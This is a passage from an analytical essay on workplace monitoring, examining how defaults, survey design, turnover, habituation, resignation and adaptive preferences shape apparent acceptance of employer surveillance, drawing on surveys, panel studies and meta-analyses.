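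A larger experiment found smaller effects from defaults alone. Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023), in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, asked 5,028 Facebook users how much money they would want for sharing data such as their posts and friend lists. People asked for 14–22% less when sharing was the default than when not sharing was the default. All participants were selling data they could still refuse to share, so the comparison measures the effect of a preselected answer, not the larger difference between losing privacy and having to buy it back.

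The prices on the form mattered more. People shown prices from $0 to $50 asked for 37–53% less than those shown prices from $50 to $100. The low prices also seem to have annoyed some participants, because the share who gave extremely high values or refused to sell at any price rose from 15.5% to 21.2%. People who valued their data less were on average younger, poorer and less educated, and the form's design also tended to influence them more. An employer that offers staff €5 a month to accept a recorder might therefore get agreement most easily from its poorest staff.

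### The same employee, recorded and unrecorded

Suppose an employee values not being recorded at $60 a month when she would lose that privacy, and at $30 a month when she would gain it. Her employer wants to put a recorder on her computer and can do so in two ways.

If the employer asks first and offers her $40 a month to accept, she refuses because she values what she would be giving up at $60.

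If the employer installs the recorder by default and then offers to remove it for $40 a month, she keeps it, because removing it is now worth only $30 to her.

The employer records her as a refusal in one case and as a satisfied user in the other, although her preferences are the same in both. She held both values from the start, and the employer's choice of starting point determined which one it saw. Her acceptance after the default is therefore weak evidence of whether she would have consented before it.

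The default determines the outcome at any price between $30 and $60. Below $30 she would pay to get rid of the recorder, and above $60 she would agree to have it. If all 400 staff in the earlier example were like her, the employer could get none or all of them recorded at the same $40 price just by choosing the default, without persuading anyone. Real staff differ, so the gap would be narrower, as it was in the mall.

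The price need not be money. An employee who wants the recorder removed may have to fill in a form, explain herself to a manager and wait for the IT department. If she counts all that as worth more than $30 a month to avoid, she will leave the recorder running. (She may also doubt that the recording would really stop, which would be digital resignation rather than an effect of her starting point.)

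This is another reason to be cautious about the survey by Brinson and colleagues. All 633 respondents already had trackers, so any weighing of privacy against benefits started from being monitored. A favourable answer doesn't show that the respondent would have agreed to the tracker before her employer installed it.

### What the calculus can still predict

Defenders of the calculus can reply that it only needs a better account of how people value privacy. Let L be the value a person puts on privacy when she would lose it, and G the value she puts on it when she would gain it, with L larger than G. Someone who isn't being recorded accepts the recorder if the benefit is greater than L, and someone who is already being recorded pays to remove it if the price is less than G. This version correctly predicts both of the employee's choices, and also that shoppers who start with the anonymous card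 will keep it more often than others will swap for it.

Lin and Strulov-Shlain use a similar model. They distinguish the value a person expresses for her data in a particular setting from the value she would put on it if the presentation didn't influence her. The design of the choice creates the gap between the two. They note that neither the researcher nor the person herself can observe the uninfluenced value.

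The calculus can also include learning. A worker who fears that her manager will read her private messages, and finds after a year that nobody has, can reasonably lower her estimate of R. Her later acceptance is then better informed than her earlier refusal. Cofone's participants valued the chance to decide later, as if they expected to learn something.

I think this reply works as a defence of the theory's ability to predict behaviour, provided researchers establish people's starting points and what information they have before looking at their choices. If researchers can fill these in afterwards, they can explain any choice, and the theory predicts nothing. *Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users* (2024) used real payments to measure what people would accept for their data, but even its results need to be read alongside earlier findings that people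 share less once someone has prompted them to think about privacy.

A worker's acceptance of monitoring is much weaker evidence of consent if her starting point affects how much she values privacy. Her acceptance shows only that she values the benefit more than her privacy from that starting point, which her employer may have chosen. Acquisti and colleagues argue that if she would value privacy differently from another starting point, the two valuations cannot both be her true preference.

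We can decide which figure matters for consent without settling which one is true. Asking to install a recorder means asking someone who is not being recorded to give that up, so the relevant figure is the $60 she would want in return. The $30 is what she would pay to undo a change that has already happened.

The case is less clear for a new employee whose computer has had a recorder on it since her first day. She may never have thought of an unrecorded screen as something she had, so an employer that asks her might only ever see the $30. Acquisti and colleagues suggest that the process can reinforce itself, because people who feel they have little privacy value it less and become more willing to sell their data, which leaves them feeling that they have even less. Their experiment tested only the first part of this process and gave each shopper a single choice, so it can't show whether valuations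 keep falling over the years.

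## Measuring whether acceptance has moved

If people come to value privacy less once they have less of it, the change should show up over time, so a single choice at a shopping mall can't reveal it. To find out whether people accept more monitoring than before, researchers have to ask at least twice, and what they can conclude depends on whom they ask the second time.

### Whom to ask the second time

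The cheapest design is to ask a new sample the same question each time, as Kugler and Strahilevitz did in their surveys about police searches. In a panel study, researchers return to the same people. In a third design, researchers place people under monitoring and follow them for months, so they know what the participants' lives were like before monitoring began.

| Design | What it can show | What can mislead it |
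|---|---|---|
| Repeated surveys of different people | Whether a group's answers have moved | New members, a different mix of people, new wording |
| A panel of the same people | Whether individuals have changed | People who drop out, and the effect of repeated interviews |
| A study of people living under monitoring | How reactions develop from the first day | Volunteers who mind less than most, and small numbers |

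Repeated surveys suit the study of norm drift, which happens across a group. Habituation happens within a person, so researchers can observe it only with the other two designs, and even then they can't easily distinguish it from other causes of change.

### A rise in which nobody changed their mind

Suppose the employer with 400 staff asks all of them whether they accept monitoring, and 120 say yes. Over the next two years, 100 of the objectors leave. The employer hires 100 replacements, 80 of whom accept monitoring, perhaps because the interviewer mentioned the recorder and people who disliked the idea went elsewhere. The employer then repeats the survey.

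| Group | People | Accept in first survey | Accept in second survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed throughout | 300 | 120 | 120 |
| Left | 100 | 0 | Not asked |
| Joined | 100 | Not asked | 80 |
| All staff at the time | 400 each time | 120 (30%) | 200 (50%) |

Acceptance has risen by 20 points, although each of the 300 people who stayed gave the same answer both times. Management would probably report that staff had got used to the recorder.

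Acceptance has still risen across the office as a whole. The norm has shifted, and the next person to object will have fewer colleagues on her side. The figures are misleading only if they are used as evidence about anyone's state of mind.

Surveying the same people again solves this problem, even if some have left, as long as the employer compares only the answers of those who took both surveys. Among the 300 who stayed, acceptance was 40% both times. But if the employer compares that 40% with the 30% it got from all 400 at the start, it will again find a 10-point rise that didn't happen.

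A steady figure can also hide change. If 60 of the 120 accepters turned against the recorder while 60 objectors came to accept it, both surveys would show 30% acceptance, and the employer would not see that 120 people had changed their minds.

### Gartner's two figures

The consultancy Gartner found the most dramatic sign of rising acceptance among employees. According to *Watching the Workers*, an article from the human resources association SHRM, Gartner found that the share of employees comfortable with their employer monitoring their email and computer use rose from 10% in 2015 to 30% in 2018. Over the same period, the share of large employers that analysed email text, logged computer use, tracked movements or monitored staff in similar ways rose from about 30% to 46%.

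Staff turnover like that in the invented office is an unlikely explanation. An objector who leaves one company usually takes a job at another, so she stays in the population sampled by a general survey. For turnover alone to add 20 points in three years, at least a fifth of all employees would have had to leave the workforce. A fifth would be enough only if everyone who left had objected and every newcomer was comfortable.

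A change in Gartner's sample could matter more. The SHRM article gives no sample size, question wording or list of countries. Gartner's *How employee productivity monitoring has evolved* reports that employees in western Europe are less comfortable with monitoring than those in East and South Asia, so a survey that added Asian respondents would show more comfort even if neither region had changed. Only a large shift in the sample would produce the whole rise, though. If 5% of the Europeans and 45% of the Asians were comfortable (both figures are invented), the Asian share of the sample would have to grow from one in eight to five in eight.

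Question wording is a more serious worry because its effects are large and easy to document. In the same SHRM article, more than half of workers were comfortable with monitoring if the employer explained its reasons. Adding an explanation to the question therefore changed the answer about as much as the answer changed over three years. In June 2018, a Harris Poll for the security company Dtex Systems found that 62% of employed Americans would be comfortable with monitoring of their work devices if it was for security and the data was anonymised, twice Gartner's figure for the same year. If someone mistook the Harris Poll for the earlier of the two surveys, they could wrongly conclude that acceptance had collapsed.

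Gartner may well have asked similar people the same question both times, in which case stated comfort did rise. But the size of the rise is too uncertain to support strong conclusions, and two surveys can't show what happened before, between or after them.

### What later surveys add

No independent pollster appears to have repeated Gartner's question. The closest thing to a repeat is the annual survey of US workers that the American Psychological Association (APA) commissions from The Harris Poll. Schwartz and Chan (2024), in *APA’s Work in America Survey*, report that 34% of workers worried that their employer used technology to spy on them during working hours. This figure seems to come from the April 2023 survey of 2,515 workers, since their slides give the same share worried about AI taking over job duties (38%) as Newswise's article on that survey, *Worries about artificial intelligence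 surveillance at work may be connected to poor mental health*. A year later, the APA's *2024 Work in America Survey* (2024) put the share worried about spying at 35%, among 2,027 workers.

The 2024 survey had a margin of error of about three points, so a one-point change can't be distinguished from sampling error. The result is some evidence against a fast decline in worry, but a drift of a point or two a year could easily go undetected in two surveys of this size taken a year apart. The question also differs from Gartner's. It measures fear of employer spying, which a worker who has read the monitoring policy and hates it may not have.

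In the same surveys, the share of workers who said that, as far as they knew, their employer used technology to monitor them fell from 53% in 2022 to 51% in 2023 and 44% in 2024. Employers may have monitored less or used tools that are harder to notice, or workers may have become habituated to the tools and stopped noticing them. Awareness of monitoring is therefore a poor measure of how much monitoring there is.

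A survey's results also depend on its mix of jobs. In the APA's figures for 2024, 77% of monitored upper managers said the monitoring improved their experience of work, compared with 47% of monitored front-line staff. A later survey with a larger share of upper managers would show more contentment, even if neither group's views had changed.

Other polls are better baselines for later surveys. Pew Research Center (2023) surveyed 11,004 US adults in December 2022, a far larger sample than the APA's, and found that 51% opposed employers using AI to record exactly what people do on their work computers. More opposed using AI to track workers' movements (61%) or log when office workers were at their desks (56%). Between 22% and 29% were unsure, depending on the use. If support rises in a later survey, it will be worth checking whether opponents changed their minds or unsure people formed an opinion,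 because only the first would show people accepting something they had objected to.

Comparing Pew's 2022 survey with a later one could falsely suggest that people have become more accepting of monitoring, because the two covered different groups and different kinds of monitoring. In 2022, Pew found opposition among the general public to AI systems that most respondents had probably never worked under. In the later survey, Pew asked employees about their own jobs, where much of the monitoring only recorded working hours. According to Workplace Insight's *Workplace monitoring is a fact of working life in the US*, 54% of these employees said their employer tracked when they started and finished, 44% said it tracked messages sent through work accounts, and on the whole they did not think the monitoring excessive.

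Gartner's figures of 10% and 30% should not be combined with a 2024 figure of 43% to show a trend. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reports the 43% from a survey by the software company Qualtrics, as the share of respondents who would probably or definitely give their employer access to their work messages and emails. The Qualtrics question described voluntary sharing to help identify and fix problems in employees' experience at work, which is about the most appealing purpose one could offer.

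Even surveys designed as a series can become hard to compare over time. The OAIC, Australia's privacy regulator, has run its survey of attitudes to privacy in its current form since 2001, but it interviewed everyone by telephone until 2013 and then changed the method. People may admit to different things on a telephone and on a screen. In Norway, Bråten (2019), in *Monitoring and surveillance in the workplace*, compared the attitudes of 6,003 employees with those from a 2010 survey. The nine-year interval is useful, but the earlier survey also covered physical controls, while the later one concentrated on digital monitoring.

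Surveys can ask people directly whether their attitudes have changed. In OAIC's *Australians more concerned about privacy as trust in AI languishes, survey finds*, 87% of respondents said they were more concerned about privacy than five years earlier. This suggests that people have not grown more relaxed, but the question covered privacy in general, and respondents had to remember how they felt five years before. Someone who had just heard about a data breach might remember being less concerned than they really were.

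### Nine years with the same smartphone users

The best long-term record of the same people concerns phones rather than offices. *From Neglect to Resignation* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed 31 smartphone users in China, aged 19 to 54 at the start. The researchers interviewed them in 2014, 2017, 2020 and 2023, using the same questions each time, in sessions of 45 to 90 minutes. If someone's later account of an earlier view differed from the transcript made at the time, the researchers treated the transcript as the better evidence.

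Of the 31 people, 25 completed all four rounds, and 20 of those 25 went through the same three stages.

In 2014 most participants accepted whatever access an app asked for because they saw it as part of how the app worked. A map needs the user's location, and a messaging app needs access to the photo album to send a photo. This functional acceptance had little to do with weighing risks. One participant, a farmer, asked what privacy an ordinary person had to speak of.

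Vigilance came next, mostly between 2014 and 2020, when participants began to see the effects of tracking. One looked at fishing gear in one app and soon saw fishing rods recommended in another. Another felt tense whenever the phone's recording light came on. A third checked the access log and found that apps had used the microphone and photo library many times while the phone was idle. A few had worse experiences, including one whose identity someone had used to take out a mortgage.

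People put a lot of effort into responding. In the 2017 and 2020 interviews, 16 people described posting or commenting less, and 13 described trying to distort the platforms' profiles of them, for instance by deleting their search history or swiping quickly past recommendations. About two-thirds became more active in changing their phone's settings. Some looked back at permissions they had granted years earlier and saw them differently.

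By 2023 most participants had largely given up. They were more worried than before, especially about AI systems that could combine small pieces of information into a profile, but they no longer believed that anything they did would help. One participant thought data access was reasonable in 2014, became suspicious in 2017 and was switching off permissions in 2020. In 2023 the same person said, "now I basically do nothing, because it cannot be solved at all".

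| Stage | Mostly when | Concern | Precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional acceptance | 2014 | Low | Few |
| Vigilance | 2017 and 2020 | Higher | Many |
| Resignation | 2023 | Highest | Few |

Concern did not decline steadily, so survey results would depend on when pollsters asked and what they asked about. A pollster who counted precautions in 2014 and 2023 would have found few in both years and concluded that nothing had changed. One who counted them in 2020 and 2023 would have found a fall and might have reported that people were coming to accept tracking. One who asked about concern would have found it rising throughout. Gartner's two readings could likewise be part of a trend that later reversed.

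Five of the 25 participants responded differently. Three were still protecting themselves in 2023, and one of them said the effort had left them a step away from breaking down. Another, who had technical knowledge, had believed since 2014 that the problem was real and insoluble. The fifth showed no interest in the issue in any of the four interviews. That person had relied on online platforms to find clients as a sex worker and said that needing exposure left no room to worry about privacy. This looks more like the position of an employee who can't safely object than like indifference.

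Dropouts could distort a panel like this, as in the invented office. Meng and colleagues followed up with the six people who had left and reached four, whose views had developed much like everyone else's. Even if the views of all six had developed differently, 20 of the original 31 participants, or 65%, would still have gone through the three stages.

The stages are less certain than the count. The researchers derived them from these interviews and then found that most of the same interviews fitted, so the pattern needs testing on other people. Classifying participants as "resigned" also required judgement, since three of the 20 still took a few precautions. The interviews may also have influenced the participants, because the same researcher talked to them about privacy every three years and sent seasonal greetings in between, which is more attention than most people give the subject.

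A panel also cannot by itself separate the effect of living with tracking from the effects of other changes over the same years. All the participants grew nine years older, saw a national privacy law come into force in 2021 and encountered chatbots at about the same time. Meng and colleagues also think that China's platforms intensified the resignation, because a few apps combine messaging, payment and identity checks, which makes them almost impossible to leave. A job can be just as hard to leave, so bossware might have a similar effect, but nobody has followed monitored employees for nine years to test this.

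### Fewer objections in Jordanian homes

A study of domestic workers is closer to an employment setting, but its design is harder to interpret. Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao (2026), in *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox*, compared 30 interviews from 2022 with 28 from 2025 about cameras and other smart devices in Jordanian homes. The interviewees included workers, householders, officials and activists. Most domestic workers in Jordan are migrants, and under the sponsorship system they cannot resign, change employers or leave the country without their employer's written approval.

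In 2022 some workers tried to question or negotiate the monitoring. By 2025 such objections were less visible, and workers described adapting to it. They avoided actions that someone might misinterpret on video, and one said she had started "acting for the camera". Householders mostly cited safety as their reason for monitoring in the first interviews, but after Jordan passed a data protection law in 2023, several argued that the law did not forbid cameras in their own homes.

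Only four of the seven domestic workers in the second study had been among the eight in the first. If the workers who objected most openly in 2022 had since lost their jobs or gone home, some of the fall in objections would be due to turnover, as in the earlier example but on a tiny scale. The recruitment rules could add to this effect, because participants needed at least two years' experience in their role, which excluded anyone who had quickly given up such work.

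The remarks of the four returning workers are therefore the most informative. In 2025, one said he could not say anything, another said she could not relax, and a third complained that one camera had become "devices everywhere". None of this sounds like growing comfort. An activist told the researchers that "what appears as acceptance is often survival". Counting only open objections would have suggested progress towards acceptance and missed the considerable strain that asking workers about it would have revealed.

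### Ten homes in Helsinki and a flat in Montpellier

Panels and surveys usually start after monitoring has begun. To observe reactions from the first day, researchers at the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology installed video cameras and microphones in ten volunteer households and logged the use of computers, smartphones, televisions and shop loyalty cards (Oulasvirta, Pihlajamaa and colleagues, 2012, *Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home*).

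Aalto University's account of the project, *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance* (2012), covers a full year. Twelve participants filled in monthly questionnaires, and the researchers interviewed them after six and twelve months. All but one felt annoyance, concern, anxiety or even anger at the surveillance, although a standard scale showed no mental distress as severe as depression. Computer logging disturbed people as much as the cameras did. Participants' concerns levelled off after about three months. At six months one household left because it found the loss of privacy unbearable.

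The researchers attributed the levelling-off to changes in participants' behaviour. Almost all of them had acted to control what the system could detect, some by hiding activities from the sensors and others by moving them out of the home. The levelling-off could also be read as a measurement of habituation. A later article in the Baltimore Times said that most participants "simply got used to it", and suggested that privacy may not be so valuable after all.

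So in the month-one questionnaire people were rating the surveillance of their ordinary lives, but by month six they were rating the surveillance of whatever they still chose to do in front of it. Their concern could stay steady and bearable because they kept working to keep it that way. The researchers found this arrangement fragile, as an unexpected social event could upset the new routines and sometimes made them impossible. The office workers on Reddit who kept their banking on a separate phone had made the same kind of adjustment, and in a survey they too might report few worries about the recorder on their work computer.

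If the household that left was the most distressed of the ten, its departure alone would have improved the average. The departure can't explain the levelling-off, which came three months earlier, but it means the twelve-month results come only from people who could bear to stay. All of them had also answered an internet advertisement for volunteers, and people who would hate cameras at home presumably did not apply.

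In Montpellier, researchers observed a change in the opposite direction. Four pairs of students took turns living in a flat with more than 70 sensors, each pair for a year. They took precautions to protect their data at first but later gave these up, which the researchers attribute to habituation. The researchers suggest that this might explain why studies disagree about the privacy paradox, since a gap between the students' concerns and their behaviour would have been found near the end of the year but not in the first weeks.

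Both groups "got used to" the sensors in the everyday sense, but the Finns kept their precautions and the students dropped theirs. This may be because people have more to hide in a family home than in a student flat that everyone knows is an experiment, or it may be chance, since the two studies had only 20 people between them. The study of eight students shows that precautions sometimes lapse within a year, but not how often, or whether the students would have resumed them if the data had gone to a landlord or an employer.

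Neither project covers what happened after the sensors were removed. *Living Inside the Black Box* (2026) examines this stage through interviews with people in China who had been required to wear monitoring devices under community corrections, a form of supervision outside prison. Months after his monitoring ended, one participant still worked out what was permitted before he went anywhere. Others stayed well inside boundaries that no longer existed. The study had no interviews from before or during the monitoring, and it describes its evidence as "reported residues, not trajectories over time". Still, it suggests that even after a system is switched off, people asked whether they accept monitoring may not answer as they would have before it was installed.

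### How the employer could find out

The employer with 400 staff could do better than most of this research at little expense if it starts early. It should survey everyone before it installs the recorder, because no later survey can recover those answers. It should then ask the same people the same questions after three months and after a year, and also survey leavers as they go and newcomers before their first day. In the invented office, this would have shown acceptance of 40% both times among those who stayed, 0% among leavers and 80% among newcomers. Those figures would have led management to ask why objectors were leaving, which the overall rise from 30% to 50% would not have done.

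The questions need to cover accepting the recorder, worrying about it, and what people do to avoid it separately, because these moved in different directions in Helsinki and China. A second office without recorders would also be a useful comparison group, if the company has one. If acceptance rises just as fast there, the recorder is probably not the cause.

To follow individuals, someone has to link each person's answers over time. Staff who know their employer can do this may give the answers it wants to hear, so the survey would be another form of monitoring, with the same pressure to agree. An outside body could hold the names and give the employer only totals, though in a team of six even a total may identify the one person who objects.

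## Telling habituation from learning and from resignation

Suppose the employer runs those surveys and finds that 60 people who objected to the recorder at first accept it a year later. Turnover can't explain the change, since the same people answered both times. They may have learned that the recorder does them no harm, stopped noticing it, or given up objecting. Their survey answers would be the same in all three cases, but only learning is a reason to trust the new answer more than the old one.

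### What each explanation predicts

A worker who has learned something can usually say what it was. For example, she may have feared that her manager would read her private messages, then seen a log showing that nobody had opened her recordings. A habituated worker can't point to anything she learned, because her response weakened through repetition alone. A resigned worker dislikes the recorder as much as before but no longer expects objecting to help.

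| | Learning | Habituation | Resignation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress over time | Falls | Falls while the recorder stays in the background | Persists |
| The employer makes the recorder noticeable again | Little changes | Attention returns, often with unease | Little changes, since the unease never left |
| Refusing becomes safe and effective | She accepts again | She decides afresh, and may go either way | She refuses |

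No single row is enough. Dislike can persist in someone who isn't resigned, such as a worker who hates the recorder but would still choose it over a two-hour commute. A reminder can also teach people something new. If the employer shows a worker her own screenshots and she sees her bank balance in one, her new unease may come from learning rather than from renewed attention. And offering people the chance to refuse tests for resignation only if they believe the offer, because a worker who suspects a trap will keep saying yes.

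Researchers have already run parts of this test. The Android study by Vance and colleagues fits habituation, since students who worried about risky permissions caught more of them when the list's appearance kept changing. The nine-year study of smartphone users in China fits resignation, because concern was highest when most people had stopped taking precautions. In Raveendhran and Fast's job-offer experiment, people who preferred being tracked by an algorithm to being tracked by a human liked no tracking even better when a company offered it.

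Clear cases of learning are harder to find. Experienced Claude Code users may be one, because they let the agent do more without approval but also interrupted it more often.

### What a quiet year can teach

Fear can fall because people understand a danger better, or just because nothing has happened yet. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Security Under Compound Threats*, found both among 19 North Korean defectors living in China without legal status, for whom a phone can lead to detention and forced return. Some had learned how digital surveillance worked and could protect themselves more precisely. Others had relaxed their precautions because time had passed without visible harm, though they understood the threat no better. The researchers call the first change "adaptive" habituation, which is learning in the terms used here, and the second "erosive" habituation.

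Each participant gave a single interview and described past changes from memory, so the researchers don't claim to have followed anyone over time. The defectors also faced far greater danger than office workers. But the distinction is still useful at work, where people often cite a year without trouble as a reason to relax.

How much a quiet year teaches depends on whether the harm would have shown. Suppose a worker thinks there is an even chance that her manager reads her private messages. Let d be the probability that she would find out within a year if he did. If she finds out nothing, the probability that he reads them is now

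(1 − d) / (2 − d)

If she would almost certainly have found out (d = 0.9), the probability drops from 50% to 9%, and she is right to relax. If she would almost certainly not have found out (d = 0.05), it drops only to 49%, so she has learned almost nothing from her year without trouble, although she may feel just as reassured.

Most bossware is closer to the second case, because workers can't see who opens their recordings. Giving staff a reliable access log makes learning possible, but the log covers only past access, so it can't rule out future function creep.

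### Does the stress wear off?

If people generally learned that monitoring was harmless, or got used to it, the distress it causes should fade. Two research teams have published meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, on how monitoring affects workers. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) combined 94 samples totaling 23,461 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and it found that monitoring increases stress.

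An earlier version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), covered 73 samples and 17,512 people. Its figures for particular outcomes can be compared with those in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022), which combined 70 samples. The figures are correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

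| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues, 2020 version | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 (21 samples) | 0.11 (34 samples) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (11 samples) | −0.10 (16 samples) |
| Performance | 0.05 (37 samples) | −0.01 (32 samples) |
| Feeling that one's privacy is invaded | 0.34 (4 samples) | Not examined |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing online | Not examined | 0.09 (11 samples) |

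The performance figures and the −0.02 for job satisfaction are too close to zero to show any effect. The 2020 version did find a small gain (0.11) in the narrower measure, task performance, so adding more studies changed the conclusion about performance but not about stress.

These effects on stress are small. If an employer monitored half its staff, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 54% of the monitored half had above-average stress, compared with 46% of the rest (assuming stress follows a bell curve). With a correlation of 0.19, the shares would be 58% and 42%. The two teams searched much of the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent results would be.

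The obvious way to look for habituation is to examine how long people had been monitored. Ravid and colleagues didn't examine this in 2020, and they list whether people "desensitize or sensitize" over time among the questions for future research. Siegel and colleagues don't include length of exposure among the factors they report either.

Siegel and colleagues' comparison of laboratory and workplace studies gives an indirect clue that stress from monitoring doesn't simply wear off. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.00 in laboratory studies and 0.16 in workplace studies. Laboratory monitoring is brief (in one experiment, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes), so if stress simply wore off, it should be greater in the laboratory than among people who have worked under monitoring for months.

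That is evidence against the idea that workers generally stop minding monitoring. The test is imperfect, because a student in a laboratory has no job to lose, and many field studies took place in call centres, where the work may be stressful anyway. But workers who found monitoring unbearable may have left before researchers arrived, which would make the field figure too low.

Another of their comparisons fits the prediction that unease returns when people notice monitoring. Monitoring correlated with stress at 0.27 when the system gave workers feedback and at −0.02 when it didn't. Regular feedback reminds people that the system is recording them, but it also tells some of them that they are too slow, which would be stressful even if people never got used to monitoring.

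Neither meta-analysis can settle whether norms have drifted. Half the studies that Siegel and colleagues used date from 2009 or earlier, and the oldest is from 1986. If workers mind monitoring less than they did in the 1980s, an average across all those years would hide the change.

The best evidence for learning may be the results on openness. In the 2020 version by Ravid and colleagues, workers who had more information about the monitoring were more satisfied (0.38, from four samples) and thought it fairer (0.22, from eight). They may have learned that the monitoring was less threatening than they had feared. Employers that explain their monitoring may also treat staff better in other ways, so the information may not be the cause.

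### Using an app that feels creepy

People can keep using something that makes them uncomfortable. *Still Creepy After All These Years* (Seberger, Shklovski and colleagues, 2022) asked 751 people about an imaginary app that recognises songs. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Creepy apps cause emotional stress* (2022), one version collected the user's location, another suggested more music by the same artists, and another posted on Facebook what the user was listening to. Some participants could approve or block those posts.

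The researchers treated an app as creepy if it crossed the user's boundaries, did so unexpectedly, and left it unclear how much of a threat it posed. Repetition should affect these three factors differently. By the fiftieth time an app posts a user's music, she expects it, so the app may feel less creepy even though it crosses the same boundary. A falling creepiness score would then be weak evidence that she had come to approve.

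Discomfort could still make people less willing to use the app, but it often wasn't enough to put them off. Other things weakened its influence, including people's knowledge about data and their general views of apps' data practices. Irina Shklovski, one of the researchers, told the university that people seem to accept the feeling "almost as a part of the user experience". But the researchers asked about an imaginary app on a single occasion, so their study can't show whether the same discomfort would have stopped people ten years earlier.

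The researchers were surprised that participants who could control the Facebook posts felt no more comfortable than the others, and that those who rated themselves as more digitally literate were more likely to keep using an invasive app. These participants may have understood the risks well enough to dismiss them, which would be learning, or they may have been overconfident, and a self-rating doesn't distinguish between the two.

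People who dislike an app's intrusive features but keep using it may be resigned, or they may have accepted a trade-off they would make again. To distinguish the two, researchers could offer an otherwise similar app without those features. Resigned users would switch at once. Many users who accepted the intrusion for a feature that depends on it would stay, because the alternative would lack that feature.

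### How resignation sustains itself

Draper and Turow connect people's sense of futility with the practices of the companies that benefit from it. The privacy researcher Alan Westin had described a large group of "privacy pragmatists", who supposedly weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each disclosure. In the Policy & Internet interview *We aren’t “rational actors” when it comes to privacy*, Nora Draper argues that this overlooks people who have opted out of the discussion altogether. A regulator who thinks the public is pragmatic will offer more choices, which resigned people will ignore.

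Choices can even help keep people resigned. Draper gives the example of someone who can choose which of her contacts see a photograph but has little say over how the platform uses the data attached to it. If her information spreads, she may blame her own settings. This may also be why control over the Facebook posts did not reassure people, since the app kept collecting data on what they listened to.

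Resignation also discourages collective action. If each of the 400 employees believes that objecting is pointless, nobody objects, and management sees no reason to reconsider. Each may be right that a single complaint would fail, but the protests at Meta suggest that 200 complaints might succeed.

Such beliefs can change when people learn something alarming. Hartzog and colleagues expected licence-plate cameras to become as unremarkable as security cameras, despite some resistance. *Why the New Surveillance Doesn't Feel Like Surveillance at All* (Cotton, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Americans were spray-painting the cameras, cutting them down and shooting at them. In one reported abuse, a Florida police officer was accused of using the cameras to track his estranged wife's car hundreds of times. Vandals are a poor sample of public opinion, but the episode shows that normalization is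 not inevitable and that learning can lower acceptance as well as raise it.

### When a resigned person comes to approve

Resignation is uncomfortable, and people may find a way to relieve the discomfort. Hartzog and colleagues describe rationalization, in which someone reconciles her behavior with her values by changing how she views the behavior. For example, a user who objects to Facebook's tracking but sees no real alternative may make herself feel better about staying by deciding that privacy is overrated, or that it is gone anyway and she might as well enjoy the benefits.

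The three-way test can fail to distinguish a worker who has talked herself into liking the recorder from one who has learned that it is harmless. She is no longer distressed, a reminder doesn't trouble her, and she might accept again if refusing were easy, so she looks the same on every row of the table. Philosophers call a preference like hers adaptive, because she formed it by adjusting her wants to the options she had.

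The standard account comes from Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster focuses on how the preference arose, which in the fox's case was through a process it neither chose nor noticed. Someone who deliberately trains herself to want less, as the Stoics recommended, instead decides which wants to give up. Elster suggests that reversibility can help distinguish learning from adaptation. If the fox wants the grapes again once they come within reach, it had only adapted, whereas someone who had tasted them and found them sour would still leave them alone.

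Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), is more concerned with what people have adapted to. One of her examples is Jayamma, an Indian woman who carried bricks for less pay than men received and didn't protest, because she thought that was how things were. Nussbaum objects to adaptation only when people get used to lacking something that everyone is entitled to. Children who give up wanting to fly like birds are no worse off for it. Her list of entitlements, which she calls central capabilities, includes freedom from unwarranted search and seizure. That is at least close to what a worker loses when her employer looks through what is on her screen.

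The two accounts can disagree about the same worker. Suppose a worker's computer has had a recorder since the first day of her first job. She hasn't had to give up a wish for an unrecorded screen, so she isn't much like the fox. That doesn't matter to Nussbaum, because people can adapt to a deprivation they have known all their lives. Now suppose another worker thought carefully about the recorder and decided to stop minding it. Elster has no objection to how she reached her view. Nussbaum would still want her to have a real option of working without a recorder, whether or not she takes it.

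### Is it paternalistic to discount her answer?

A worker who likes the recorder might reasonably resent a philosopher who tells her that her preference doesn't count. Uma Narayan made a similar objection in 2002 about veiled women in a Sufi community in Delhi. Outsiders tend to see these women as either prisoners or dupes, and so miss how they weigh the drawbacks of veiling against its benefits. An employee who accepts a recorder in exchange for working at home may be weighing drawbacks and benefits in a similar way.

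Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that an adapted preference can still give a person good reason to act if she would endorse it on reflection. People adjust their wants to their options all the time, and often wisely. Someone who won't become a concert pianist does well to find that she enjoys teaching. A dislike of monitoring can also be an adapted preference. A worker who hates recorders because she spent 20 years in offices without them has adapted to those offices, and it isn't obvious why her preference should be the authentic one.

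These objections succeed against anyone who would overrule the worker. They are less effective against the more modest claim that her acceptance is poor evidence for the employer to rely on. She can still have the recorder if that claim is right, but the employer can't use her acceptance to justify the practice that produced it.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader argues that if we suspect people have adapted their preferences to bad conditions, we should talk to them and improve their options rather than decide for them. She recommends working out with them what they would want under better conditions. An employer applying this approach would make it possible for workers to refuse monitoring, then ask them again.

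The modest claim still has a cost. If a regulator distrusted acceptance so much that it banned recorders outright, the employee who prefers one to commuting would lose the bargain she wanted. Suspicion of adaptation supports giving people a real alternative much better than it supports a ban. (A ban might still be right for other reasons, such as the harm to clients whose messages appear on the screen.)

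### Normalization as a problem of governance

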